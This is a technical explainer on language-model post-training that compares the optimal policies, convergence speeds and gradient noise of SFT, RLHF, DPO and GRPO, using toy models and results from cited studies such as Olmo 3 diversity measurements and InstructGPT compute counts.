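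That result assumes an unlimited supply of demonstrations. A real dataset usually has one answer per prompt, so the best policy on the training set recites that answer every time and has a loss of zero. Repeated passes over a small dataset push the model towards this, but trainers normally stop long before it gets there. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the demonstrated answers still had an average log-probability of −90 after SFT, compared with 0 for perfect recitation. Many policies would recite the training set equally well but differ from each other on new prompts. They all have the same training loss, so which one the model approaches depends on the starting model and the path of training.

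Instruction tuning has the same kind of optimum as supervised finetuning, but on its own data. A broad dataset takes longer to memorise, and similar prompts with different answers may act like several demonstrations for one prompt.

### RLHF: the reference model, reweighted

To find the best policy under the RLHF objective, define a candidate that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$:

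$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Put into the RLHF objective for a single prompt, it yields

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

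$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the last term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula from the curvature of the objective and notes that the optimum is unique and gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, and that the reference model prefers the worst of them:

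| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, $\beta=1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | below 0.0001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.9999 |

For $\beta=1$, the three weights before normalisation are $0.6$, $0.3e = 0.82$ and $0.1e^2 = 0.74$. Dividing them by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities. The policy has an expected reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30. Moving more probability to C would raise the reward, but it would raise the penalty by more.

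C has the highest reward throughout, yet it becomes the most likely answer only when $\beta$ falls below 0.91. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in general, two answers are equally likely at the optimum when the gap in their rewards equals $\beta$ times the gap in their reference log-probabilities. They also show that the optimum becomes extreme at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another to which the reference model gave the same probability.

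Without the KL penalty, which many RLVR projects drop, any policy that produces only top-scoring answers is optimal. The reference model then affects the result only as the starting point for training.

### When DPO has the same optimum

DPO shares this optimum, for the same $\beta$ and reference model, if four conditions hold:

- Raters choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with rewards equal to those in the RLHF objective.
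- The policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$.
- The comparisons are plentiful and cover every answer that matters.
- Training actually reaches the minimum of the loss.

Comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an added constant, but *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this constant does not affect the optimal policy. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, a reward written in terms of the policy can represent any Bradley-Terry preferences. In the example, C's reward is 2 higher than A's, so raters should prefer C to A 88 percent of the time. At the optimum for $\beta=1$, C's log-probability has risen by 1.23 and A's has fallen by 0.77, so the difference between the two changes is also 2.

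Finite datasets usually don't meet the condition of plentiful comparisons. Most hold a single judgment for each pair, so the observed preference is 100 percent, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. No finite gap between their log-probabilities minimises the loss, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is similar to SFT memorising its demonstrations.

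Gaps in coverage cause a different problem. If raters only ever compare A with B, the DPO loss depends on the ratio between those two probabilities and not on the probability of C. A policy with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for A, B and C has the same loss as one that gives C 0.99 and divides the rest between A and B in the same ratio. The losses would be equal even if C were a terrible answer, because the data contain no information about its quality.

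A reward model trained on the same comparisons could also score C wrongly. But RLHF samples from the current policy, so the KL penalty applies to whatever answers the policy has started to produce. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.99 is penalized for its divergence of 2.2 from the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that methods that train on a fixed set of comparisons reach the optimal policy only if the data cover all answers, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The paper proposes keeping DPO's fixed comparisons but measuring the KL penalty on fresh samples.

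DPO's loss does not depend on answers outside the pairs, which may also have contributed to the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland observed. When the comparisons come from another model, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends finetuning the reference model on the chosen answers first, as a precaution.

### Forward and reverse KL

Both derivations above end in a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. SFT minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the target distribution, so it is most sensitive to likely target answers that the policy gives too little probability. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own answers, so it is most sensitive to answers the policy produces that are unlikely under $\pi^*$.

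Many writers conclude from this that SFT spreads probability over all the good answers while reinforcement learning concentrates it on a few. Lambert describes SFT as "mode covering" and reinforcement learning as "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise attributes the lack of variety in models trained with RLVR to reverse KL.

The usual illustration of forward and reverse KL fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) explains that forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks and the empty space between them, while reverse KL tends to settle on one peak. They differ because one bell curve cannot match two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a distribution that could take any shape, and both divergences led to the full target. A language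 model is not perfectly flexible, but it is much closer to this case than to the single bell curve.

With these three answers, RLHF's optimum can be more or less concentrated than the reference model, depending on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, as well as the rewards and the reference probabilities. At $\beta=1$, the optimum is more evenly spread, with an entropy of 1.09 against the reference model's 0.90. At $\beta=0.5$, it is more concentrated than the reference model.

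Reversing the penalty does not reliably spread the answers either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, leads to a different family of optima:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this gives C a probability of 0.48 at $\beta=1$, compared with 0.34 under the usual penalty. At $\beta=0.1$ the order reverses, with 0.94 against 0.9999. The second comparison is closer to practice, where $\beta$ is small, and it fits an experiment with checked maths answers in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). There the reverse penalty worked better on Qwen3-1.7B, and the suggested reason is that the forward one kept entropy higher than was useful.

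Giving correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0 also limits diversity. Because all correct answers have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the relative odds that the reference model gave them. If the reference model made one correct solution a thousand times as likely as another, the optimal policy does too, at every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving rarer good answers a bonus that exactly offsets their lower reference probability. They report better quality and more variety in language models with either direction of the KL penalty.

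Training without a penalty can favour one correct answer over another more than that optimum does. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a wrong one has 0.1, and we apply small, exact policy gradient steps to the three logits. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01, the correct ones have probabilities of 0.79 and 0.20, so the odds between them have risen from two to one to about four to one. The likelier answer's logit rises faster because the policy samples that answer more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only resists it.

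The direction of the KL divergence may still matter before training converges. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that, in a single gradient step towards the same target, reverse KL rearranges probability more aggressively than forward KL. A run that stops early could therefore show a difference between the two that would disappear at the optimum.

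### How varied the answers are in practice

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. The last stage used RLVR with no KL penalty, so these are not measurements of RLHF.

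| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that used it, the reverse of what the usual claim predicts. A possible explanation follows from the formula for SFT's optimum. The Think demonstrations came from two other models, so a policy that matched them perfectly would still be narrow. SFT can also restore diversity. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, trained on answers from a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. Its data also left out the reasoning traces, so the wider range of sources may not be the only cause.

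RL-Zero's high diversity figure should also be read with caution, because the models improved less. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, against 93 percent for Think, and some diversity comes from varied wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57 to 64 percent of the loss in diversity remained on maths tasks, but less than 10 percent remained on HumanEval, a coding test. On creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove, diversity fell by 63 percent, even though an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time.

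Reinforcement learning can remove much more diversity on a particular task than it does on average. On GSM8K, Instruct's RLVR stage removed 37 percent of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 5 percent across all tasks. The GSM8K reward is the same for every correct solution, and the policy already gave one solution a higher probability than the others.

Evidence from training with a reward model is older or narrower. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made a model's answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Tomihari's GRPO run with a reward model also reduced entropy and variety. RLHF as developers normally run it seems to make answers less varied, but SFT on uniform demonstrations can reduce variety at least as much.

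### Training on one objective after another

A developer who runs SFT and then preference training optimizes two objectives in turn. The second stage does not optimize the first objective, so it can move the model away from the first optimum. Fernando and colleagues define the best compromise between the two as the lowest value of $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ for a chosen weight $\lambda$. They prove that for some datasets, sequential training cannot reach this compromise for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, however long both stages run. Their theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, as when someone finetunes a model that has already had preference training, but not the usual order of SFT followed by DPO.

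The proof assumes a softmax policy with fixed, bounded features and the same number of updates in each stage. It uses a model with a single weight $\theta$ and two prompts. On one prompt, raters prefer an answer with probability $\sigma(-\theta/2)$. On the other, the demonstration has probability $\sigma(\theta/2)$. DPO keeps lowering $\theta$ and SFT keeps raising it, so a long enough SFT stage carries it well past the best compromise. If each update instead uses one of the two losses chosen at random, the expected distance from the best compromise shrinks to zero at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates.

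The same example also goes wrong in the usual order, SFT followed by DPO. If training starts at $\theta=0$ with $\beta=1$ and equal steps in both stages, DPO lowers $\theta$ by exactly as much as SFT raised it, and the demonstrated answer returns to its original probability of one half. A value of $\theta$ midway between the two endpoints would have kept both losses low.

A real model has billions of weights, so two prompts need not compete for the same one. Fernando and colleagues found some conflict between the datasets in their experiments, but less than in the constructed example. The theorem proves that the problem can occur, but its size in practice has to be measured experimentally.

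Their main experiment trained Llama-3-8B in the usual order, first with SFT on answers written by GPT-4 and then with DPO on human comparisons. They divided four passes between the two stages and compared the result with random alternation between SFT and DPO, using matching weights. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' answers against those people had chosen in held-out comparisons. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

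| Passes of SFT, then DPO | Win rate, in sequence | Win rate, alternating | MMLU, in sequence | MMLU, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 1 | 57.2% | 88.3% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| 2, then 2 | 65.6% | 85.8% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| 1, then 3 | 59.4% | 87.3% | 72.7% | 75.5% |

The gap in win rate is large, and forgetting may explain it. In smaller runs on Pythia-1B, the last training stage had the most influence on the sequential model. When SFT came first, the sequential model did better than the alternating one on the DPO loss and worse on the SFT loss. When DPO came first, the final model leaned towards SFT even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. If Llama behaved similarly, its sequential models lost win rate because they had forgotten some of what they learned from the GPT-4 answers, not because they had learned the preferences badly.

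A higher SFT loss doesn't always mean a worse model, because a model that has learned to write better answers than its demonstrations will also give those demonstrations a lower probability. The win rates are therefore stronger evidence against sequential training than the weighted sum of losses. But they come from DPO, so they don't show how much sequential training would hurt RLHF with a reward model.

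## How fast each method converges

Many training runs stop long before they reach the optimum. How far they get depends on how large the updates are at each point in training. In the two-answer model from "What a single update does to the model", we can use calculus to derive the training time for each method.

### Training times in the two-answer model

As before, SFT pushes the good answer's logit $z$ at a rate of $1-p$ and the plain policy gradient at a rate of $p(1-p)$. GRPO's rate depends on group size. For very large groups, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang et al., 2026) derives a gradient that equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in this setup.

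If steps are small, the time needed for a small change in $z$ is the change divided by the push. Adding up these times between a starting and a final logit gives

$$t_{\text{SFT}} = \big[z + e^{z}\big], \qquad t_{\text{PG}} = \big[2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}\big], \qquad t_{\text{GRPO}} = \big[4\sinh(z/2)\big]$$

where the brackets mean the value at the end minus the value at the start. One unit of time is one update with a step size of 1, or ten updates with a step size of 0.1. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to $z=-4.6$ and a probability of 0.5 to $z=0$, so SFT takes $(0+1)-(-4.6+0.01)=5.6$ units to get from one to the other.

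| Change in $p$ | SFT | Policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 7.9 | 1,013 | 63 | 387 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 5.6 | 108 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 103 | 108 | 20 | 44 |

When the good answer starts with a probability of 0.01, SFT raises it to one half about 19 times as fast as the plain policy gradient. When it starts at 0.001, SFT is 128 times as fast. The advantage disappears above one half because SFT's updates also shrink as the good answer becomes likely.

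GRPO with very large groups is the fastest method from 0.01 to 0.99, taking 39 units against 108 for SFT. This ranking assumes equal step sizes, but developers tune the step size separately for each method. Changing the step size rescales a whole column of the table but does not alter how the time grows as the starting probability $p$ shrinks. The time grows with $\ln(1/p)$ for SFT, with $1/\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO with very large groups, and with $1/p$ for the plain policy gradient. With groups of eight, GRPO also grows with $1/p$ when $p$ is very small, because a group with no successes provides no signal. The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is therefore largest when success is rare.

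### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

In the toy model, the policy gradient's push of $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related result for any language model that turns logits into token probabilities with a softmax. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$ and $s(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own answers. For rewards between −1 and 1,

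$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\, s(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write earn about the same reward, the expected gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is terrible.

The proof picks a threshold $c$ and separates answers whose reward is within $c$ of the average from the outliers. Rewards near the average are almost constant, and a constant reward produces no gradient, so these answers contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the outliers have a total probability of at most $s^2/c^2$, which limits their contribution to $4L\gamma s^2/c^2$. Setting $c=s^{2/3}$ makes both limits proportional to $s^{2/3}$, and adding them gives the bound $6L\gamma s^{2/3}$.

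PPO has the same problem at the start of each batch, when its gradient equals the policy gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt with almost no gradient still contributes little to the update compared with the others.

The bound is loose. In the toy model at $p=0.01$, it allows a gradient about 130 times as large as the actual gradient, and for a 200-token answer the factor $6L$ is 1,200. The theorem proves that gradients vanish in the limit, but we need experiments to find out whether this slows real training.

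Razin and colleagues compared PPO with SFT on seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards. The rewards were task metrics or learned scores, not human preferences. In three of the datasets, many prompts started with low rewards that hardly varied. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward had a correlation of 0.48 and 0.46 with the change in its reward under PPO, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under SFT. PPO also did worse relative to SFT on datasets where prompts with low, nearly constant initial rewards were more common.

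These correlations could instead be due to sampling, since a policy that rarely samples a good answer also gets poor estimates of the gradient. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per input, then finetuned it towards a single label, which earned a reward of 1 while all others earned −1. For some inputs, the model had learned not to give the rewarded label, so almost all its probability was on labels that earned −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on all inputs.

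For a linear version of this experiment, they prove that the right label takes time of at least order $1/s^2$ to become the most likely one under reinforcement learning, and at most order $\ln(1/s)$ under SFT. This matches the toy model, where $s^2$ is roughly $p$ when success is rare.

A short SFT stage gets the model past the slow part. On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by PPO reached 0.54. Larger step sizes, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all lowered PPO's reward. The reward gained during PPO, which excludes the gain from SFT itself, was 5 to 18 times as large after an SFT stage as without one. With 1 percent of the labelled inputs and 40 percent of the usual SFT steps, the final reward was 96 percent of that reached with a full SFT stage. This supports the usual order of the stages, in which SFT makes good answers common enough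 for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce.

### Accurate reward models and slow training

In RLHF, the variation in rewards depends on the reward model as well as the policy. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the gaps between them, which affect how fast the policy trains.

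Suppose a reward model always scores the good answer in the toy model higher than the bad one, but only by 0.01. Its accuracy is perfect, but the plain policy gradient is 100 times smaller than before, so raising the probability of the good answer from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 10,800 units of time. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the probability never reaches 0.5, because the optimum raises the odds of the good answer by only about a tenth. GRPO would avoid the slow gradient because it divides out the gap between the two scores.

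Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The same lower bound applies to the true reward. For policies with a separate logit for every answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly. The inaccurate model in this proof is artificial and gives a single good answer a much higher score than all the others. Both results assume exact gradients and very small steps.

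Their experiments are closer to ordinary RLHF, although another reward model, ArmoRM, replaced human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After putting all scores on a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B with each reward model using RLOO, a policy gradient algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt.

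The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance, 0.11, and the true reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.63, ranked only 66 percent of pairs correctly on the policy's own answers. After one pass over the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Six reward models are too few for these figures to be precise, but the squeezed model is a controlled test of variance because it ranks answers exactly as ArmoRM does.

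Fast training is only an advantage if the reward model's scores are reasonably accurate. The average of a reward model's variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in true reward, and predicted it better than variance alone. In further experiments with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most for every policy, but did not produce the highest true reward because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, since one reward model's scores can vary widely over one policy's answers and hardly at all over another's. Developers therefore cannot predict the speed of an RLHF run from the reward model alone.

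### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Theorists have proved that softmax policy gradient reaches the optimum in simplified settings. Mei and colleagues proved the standard results in 2020 for policies with a separate logit for each action in each situation. Without an entropy penalty, the distance from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. With an entropy penalty, it shrinks like $e^{-Ct}$ for some constant $C$. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) reviews these results and extends the exponential rate to policies that weight a fixed set of features. The extension assumes exact gradients and features rich enough to express the value of every action, and its constant depends on where training starts.

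Exponential convergence can still be slow, because $C$ can be tiny. In the toy model, a KL penalty multiplies the policy gradient by $1-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})$, where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's logit. If training starts from the reference model, this factor starts at 1 and then falls, so the penalty does not speed up the escape from rare success. With an initial success probability of 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$, the remaining distance from the optimum takes about 780 units of time to halve once training is close to the optimum.

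*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a softmax policy trained without a penalty can spend a time exponential in the size of the problem in regions where the objective is nearly flat. No one has proved that an entropy penalty prevents this. The paper replaces the softmax with a different function and proves that training time then grows only polynomially, even with sampled gradients. The proof covers finite problems in which training can start in any situation and the reference policy gives every action some probability. Pretrained language models already use a softmax, so developers could not simply switch to the alternative.

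Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compare supervised training and reinforcement learning within one theory. Their model has fixed features and trains only its last layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and some setting of the weights gives every correct token a higher logit than its rivals by a margin $\gamma$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an average error of $\varepsilon$ requires

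$$\text{supervised: } \frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon} \text{ labelled answers}, \qquad \text{policy gradient: } \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) \text{ scored answers}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the base model gives to the correct answer, and the policy gradient result applies to prompts on which this probability is at least $\alpha$.

If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, reinforcement learning needs about twice as many answers as supervised training. The toy model gives the same ratio over the whole range from 0.01 to 0.99, with 216 units for reinforcement learning and 108 for supervised training. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as many answers. On prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the answer.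 Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns only from a pass or fail on the whole answer can do substantially better. A reward that checks the answer after each token can remove the exponential growth.

Real prompts often have many acceptable answers, so assuming that only one is correct makes reinforcement learning look slower than it often is.

Theorists disagree about whether GRPO converges faster than the plain policy gradient. Ge and colleagues prove that GRPO has a better convergence bound if the standard deviation of the reward, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. They attribute this to the objective curving less on prompts where the reward varies less, which lets GRPO safely take larger steps there. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt, and prompts whose gradients do not interfere. It also bounds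 only the size of the gradient, which can be small even far from the optimum.

*SeeUPO* (2026) argues the opposite, that dividing by the standard deviation breaks the convergence guarantee unless the deviation happens to be 1 for every prompt. The disagreement is mostly about interference between prompts. With pass/fail rewards and exact averages, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts instead of the average of $p$, the policy's success rate on each prompt, because the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is one over the standard deviation. If the policy can succeed on every prompt at once, both averages have the same maximum. If improving on some prompts makes the policy worse on others, GRPO can converge to a policy with a lower average reward. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at the start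 of a run but increasingly coupled by the end.

In the RLVR experiments, GRPO's division helped only some of the time. On school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made no difference during the first 100 steps, when many groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong. By step 300 it had produced a lead of about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead later narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems gained nothing measurable. GRPO's large early advantage in the toy model therefore seems to depend on groups much larger than eight.

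### Updates and compute in InstructGPT

InstructGPT's developers published enough detail to count the updates in a full RLHF project. The table gives the settings for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 13,000 | about 31,000 |
| Answers processed | 208,000, in 16 passes | 256,000, all newly sampled |
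| Answers per update | 8 | 64 |
| Updates | about 26,000 | about 4,000 |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 4.9 | 60 |

PPO collected its answers in 500 batches of 512 and split each batch across eight updates. It processed slightly more answers than SFT in far fewer updates, but its reported compute was 12 times that of SFT.

Most of that difference may come from additional training on pretraining text rather than from reinforcement learning. The figure of 60 is for a version of PPO that also trained on eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if each pretraining example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, these examples would account for roughly 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. The developers did not report the split, so the ratio of 12 is a poor estimate of how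 much more compute PPO needs than SFT. Even the full 60 was less than 2 percent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

In the same project, the developers also finetuned GPT-3 on the FLAN collection, a broad instruction-tuning dataset. The reward model's score for the finetuned model's answers stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, or some 6,000 updates. The score was still fairly low at that point, since raters preferred the SFT model.

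These counts do not measure which method converges faster, because PPO started from a model already trained with SFT and the developers did not train both to a common target.

### Demonstrations against rewards on the same tasks

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) started both methods from the same model and tested them on the same tasks. Each task describes a faulty training run on graphics processors (GPUs), with its settings and log excerpts. The model has to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program gives partial credit for each part, so the reinforcement learning here is RLVR.

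The base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged 0.311 on the hard test set. One pass of SFT over 1,200 demonstrations raised the score to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. In a longer run, 60 steps of GRPO raised the score from 0.309 to 0.325, and two passes of SFT raised it to 0.828.

The comparison is lopsided. Each GRPO step used 16 prompts with eight answers each, so 15 steps covered at most 240 of the 1,200 training tasks, and 60 steps covered at most 960, less than one pass. The step size was small, at $10^{-6}$, and Sagtani and Garg ran one algorithm on one model with one random seed. The SFT model learned from perfect answers written by the program that generated the tasks. In most real projects, people or other models write the demonstrations and make mistakes. Ge and colleagues also saw no benefit from GRPO's normalisation until after step 100, so 60 steps may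 be too few to judge the algorithm.

Rare success explains only part of the result. If a score of 0.311 meant that the model solved each task 31 percent of the time, the toy model would predict that the plain policy gradient needs less than twice as long as SFT to reach 0.785. But the score includes partial credit, so the model can reach 0.311 while almost never getting some parts of a task right. The two types of task with the lowest initial scores, 0.11 and 0.12, gained 0.002 each in 60 steps of GRPO, while one that started at 0.41 gained 0.066. The pattern is not consistent, though, because another type that started at 0.64 also gained only 0.002.

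The study is good evidence that 1,200 perfect demonstrations improve performance far more than 60 conservative GRPO steps on tasks like these. It does not establish whether GRPO would catch up, or how long that would take. At a constant rate of 1.6 points per 60 steps, GRPO would need about 1,800 steps to match one pass of SFT, but progress could speed up as successes become more common.

Sagtani and Garg also ran 60 steps of GRPO after SFT, which should be the best order for reinforcement learning. The score rose only from 0.828 to 0.830, and the gain on the task types chosen in advance for the main comparison was too small to distinguish from zero. On a separate test set with altered tasks, the corresponding gain was 0.33 points, just distinguishable from zero. Low reward variance may again be the reason. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not fully mastered, all three sampled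 answers received the same score, usually because the model repeated the same mistake. So SFT can make good answers common enough for reinforcement learning on some prompts, while on others the model still makes consistent errors that provide hardly any gradient.

In *GTA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and GRPO on more equal amounts of data. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on four text classification datasets for three to four passes, with GRPO rewarded for correct labels and formatting. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 58.8 to 82.5 percent, while SFT reached 91.4 percent. On the other three datasets, SFT led by 1 to 2.5 points. GRPO learns these tasks with enough steps, but it still trailed SFT after the same number of passes, even though it sampled 16 answers to every prompt.

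## Noise in the updates

The training times in the previous section are based on the assumption that every update equals its average. A real update comes from a batch of perhaps a few dozen to a few thousand examples, and another batch would have moved the weights differently. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) gives the usual view that SFT is stable but biased towards its dataset, while GRPO has little bias but a high gradient variance. Single updates and whole training runs can differ in how noisy they are, and the evidence about each is quite different.

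A reinforcement learning update varies for several reasons:

- **Prompts.** Each batch contains only some of the prompts, and each prompt pushes the weights in its own direction.
- **Sampled answers.** The policy could have written other answers to the same prompts.
- **Advantage estimates.** The expected score is itself an estimate. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, the average of eight scores typically misses the true value of 0.5 by about 0.18.
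- **The random seed.** It sets the order of the data, the sampling and the starting values of any new weights, so runs with different seeds show the accumulated effect of chance.

SFT doesn't sample answers or estimate advantages, but its demonstrations still vary, because a dataset usually holds one of the many answers people might have written to each prompt. The next section covers a further problem, disagreement among human labellers.

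For a batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ answers each and exact advantages, the variances add up as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{P}\left(\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\bar g_x\big] + \frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid x)\big]\right)$$

where $\bar g_x$ is the average gradient on prompt $x$. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

### The sampled gradient in the two-answer model

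Suppose again that the good answer scores 1 and the bad one 0. If we subtract nothing from the scores, a good answer contributes a gradient of $1-p$ and a bad one contributes nothing. The mean is $p(1-p)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)^3$. At $p=0.01$, 99 samples in 100 on average give no gradient and the other gives 0.99, so the mean is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is 0.0985, about ten times as large.

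Averaging over $B$ samples divides the variance by $B$, so the noise shrinks to the size of the signal when

$$B = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 99 at $p=0.01$. This ratio is the gradient noise scale. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced it and found that it predicts the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude, in tasks where that size ranged from 20 to over 10 million.

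Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every score leaves the mean unchanged but changes the variance to $p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$. The table uses the average reward as the baseline, so $b=p$. Its middle columns give the number of answers at which noise equals signal.

| $p$ | Nothing subtracted | Average reward subtracted | Groups of eight with identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 97 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.1 | 43% |
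| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
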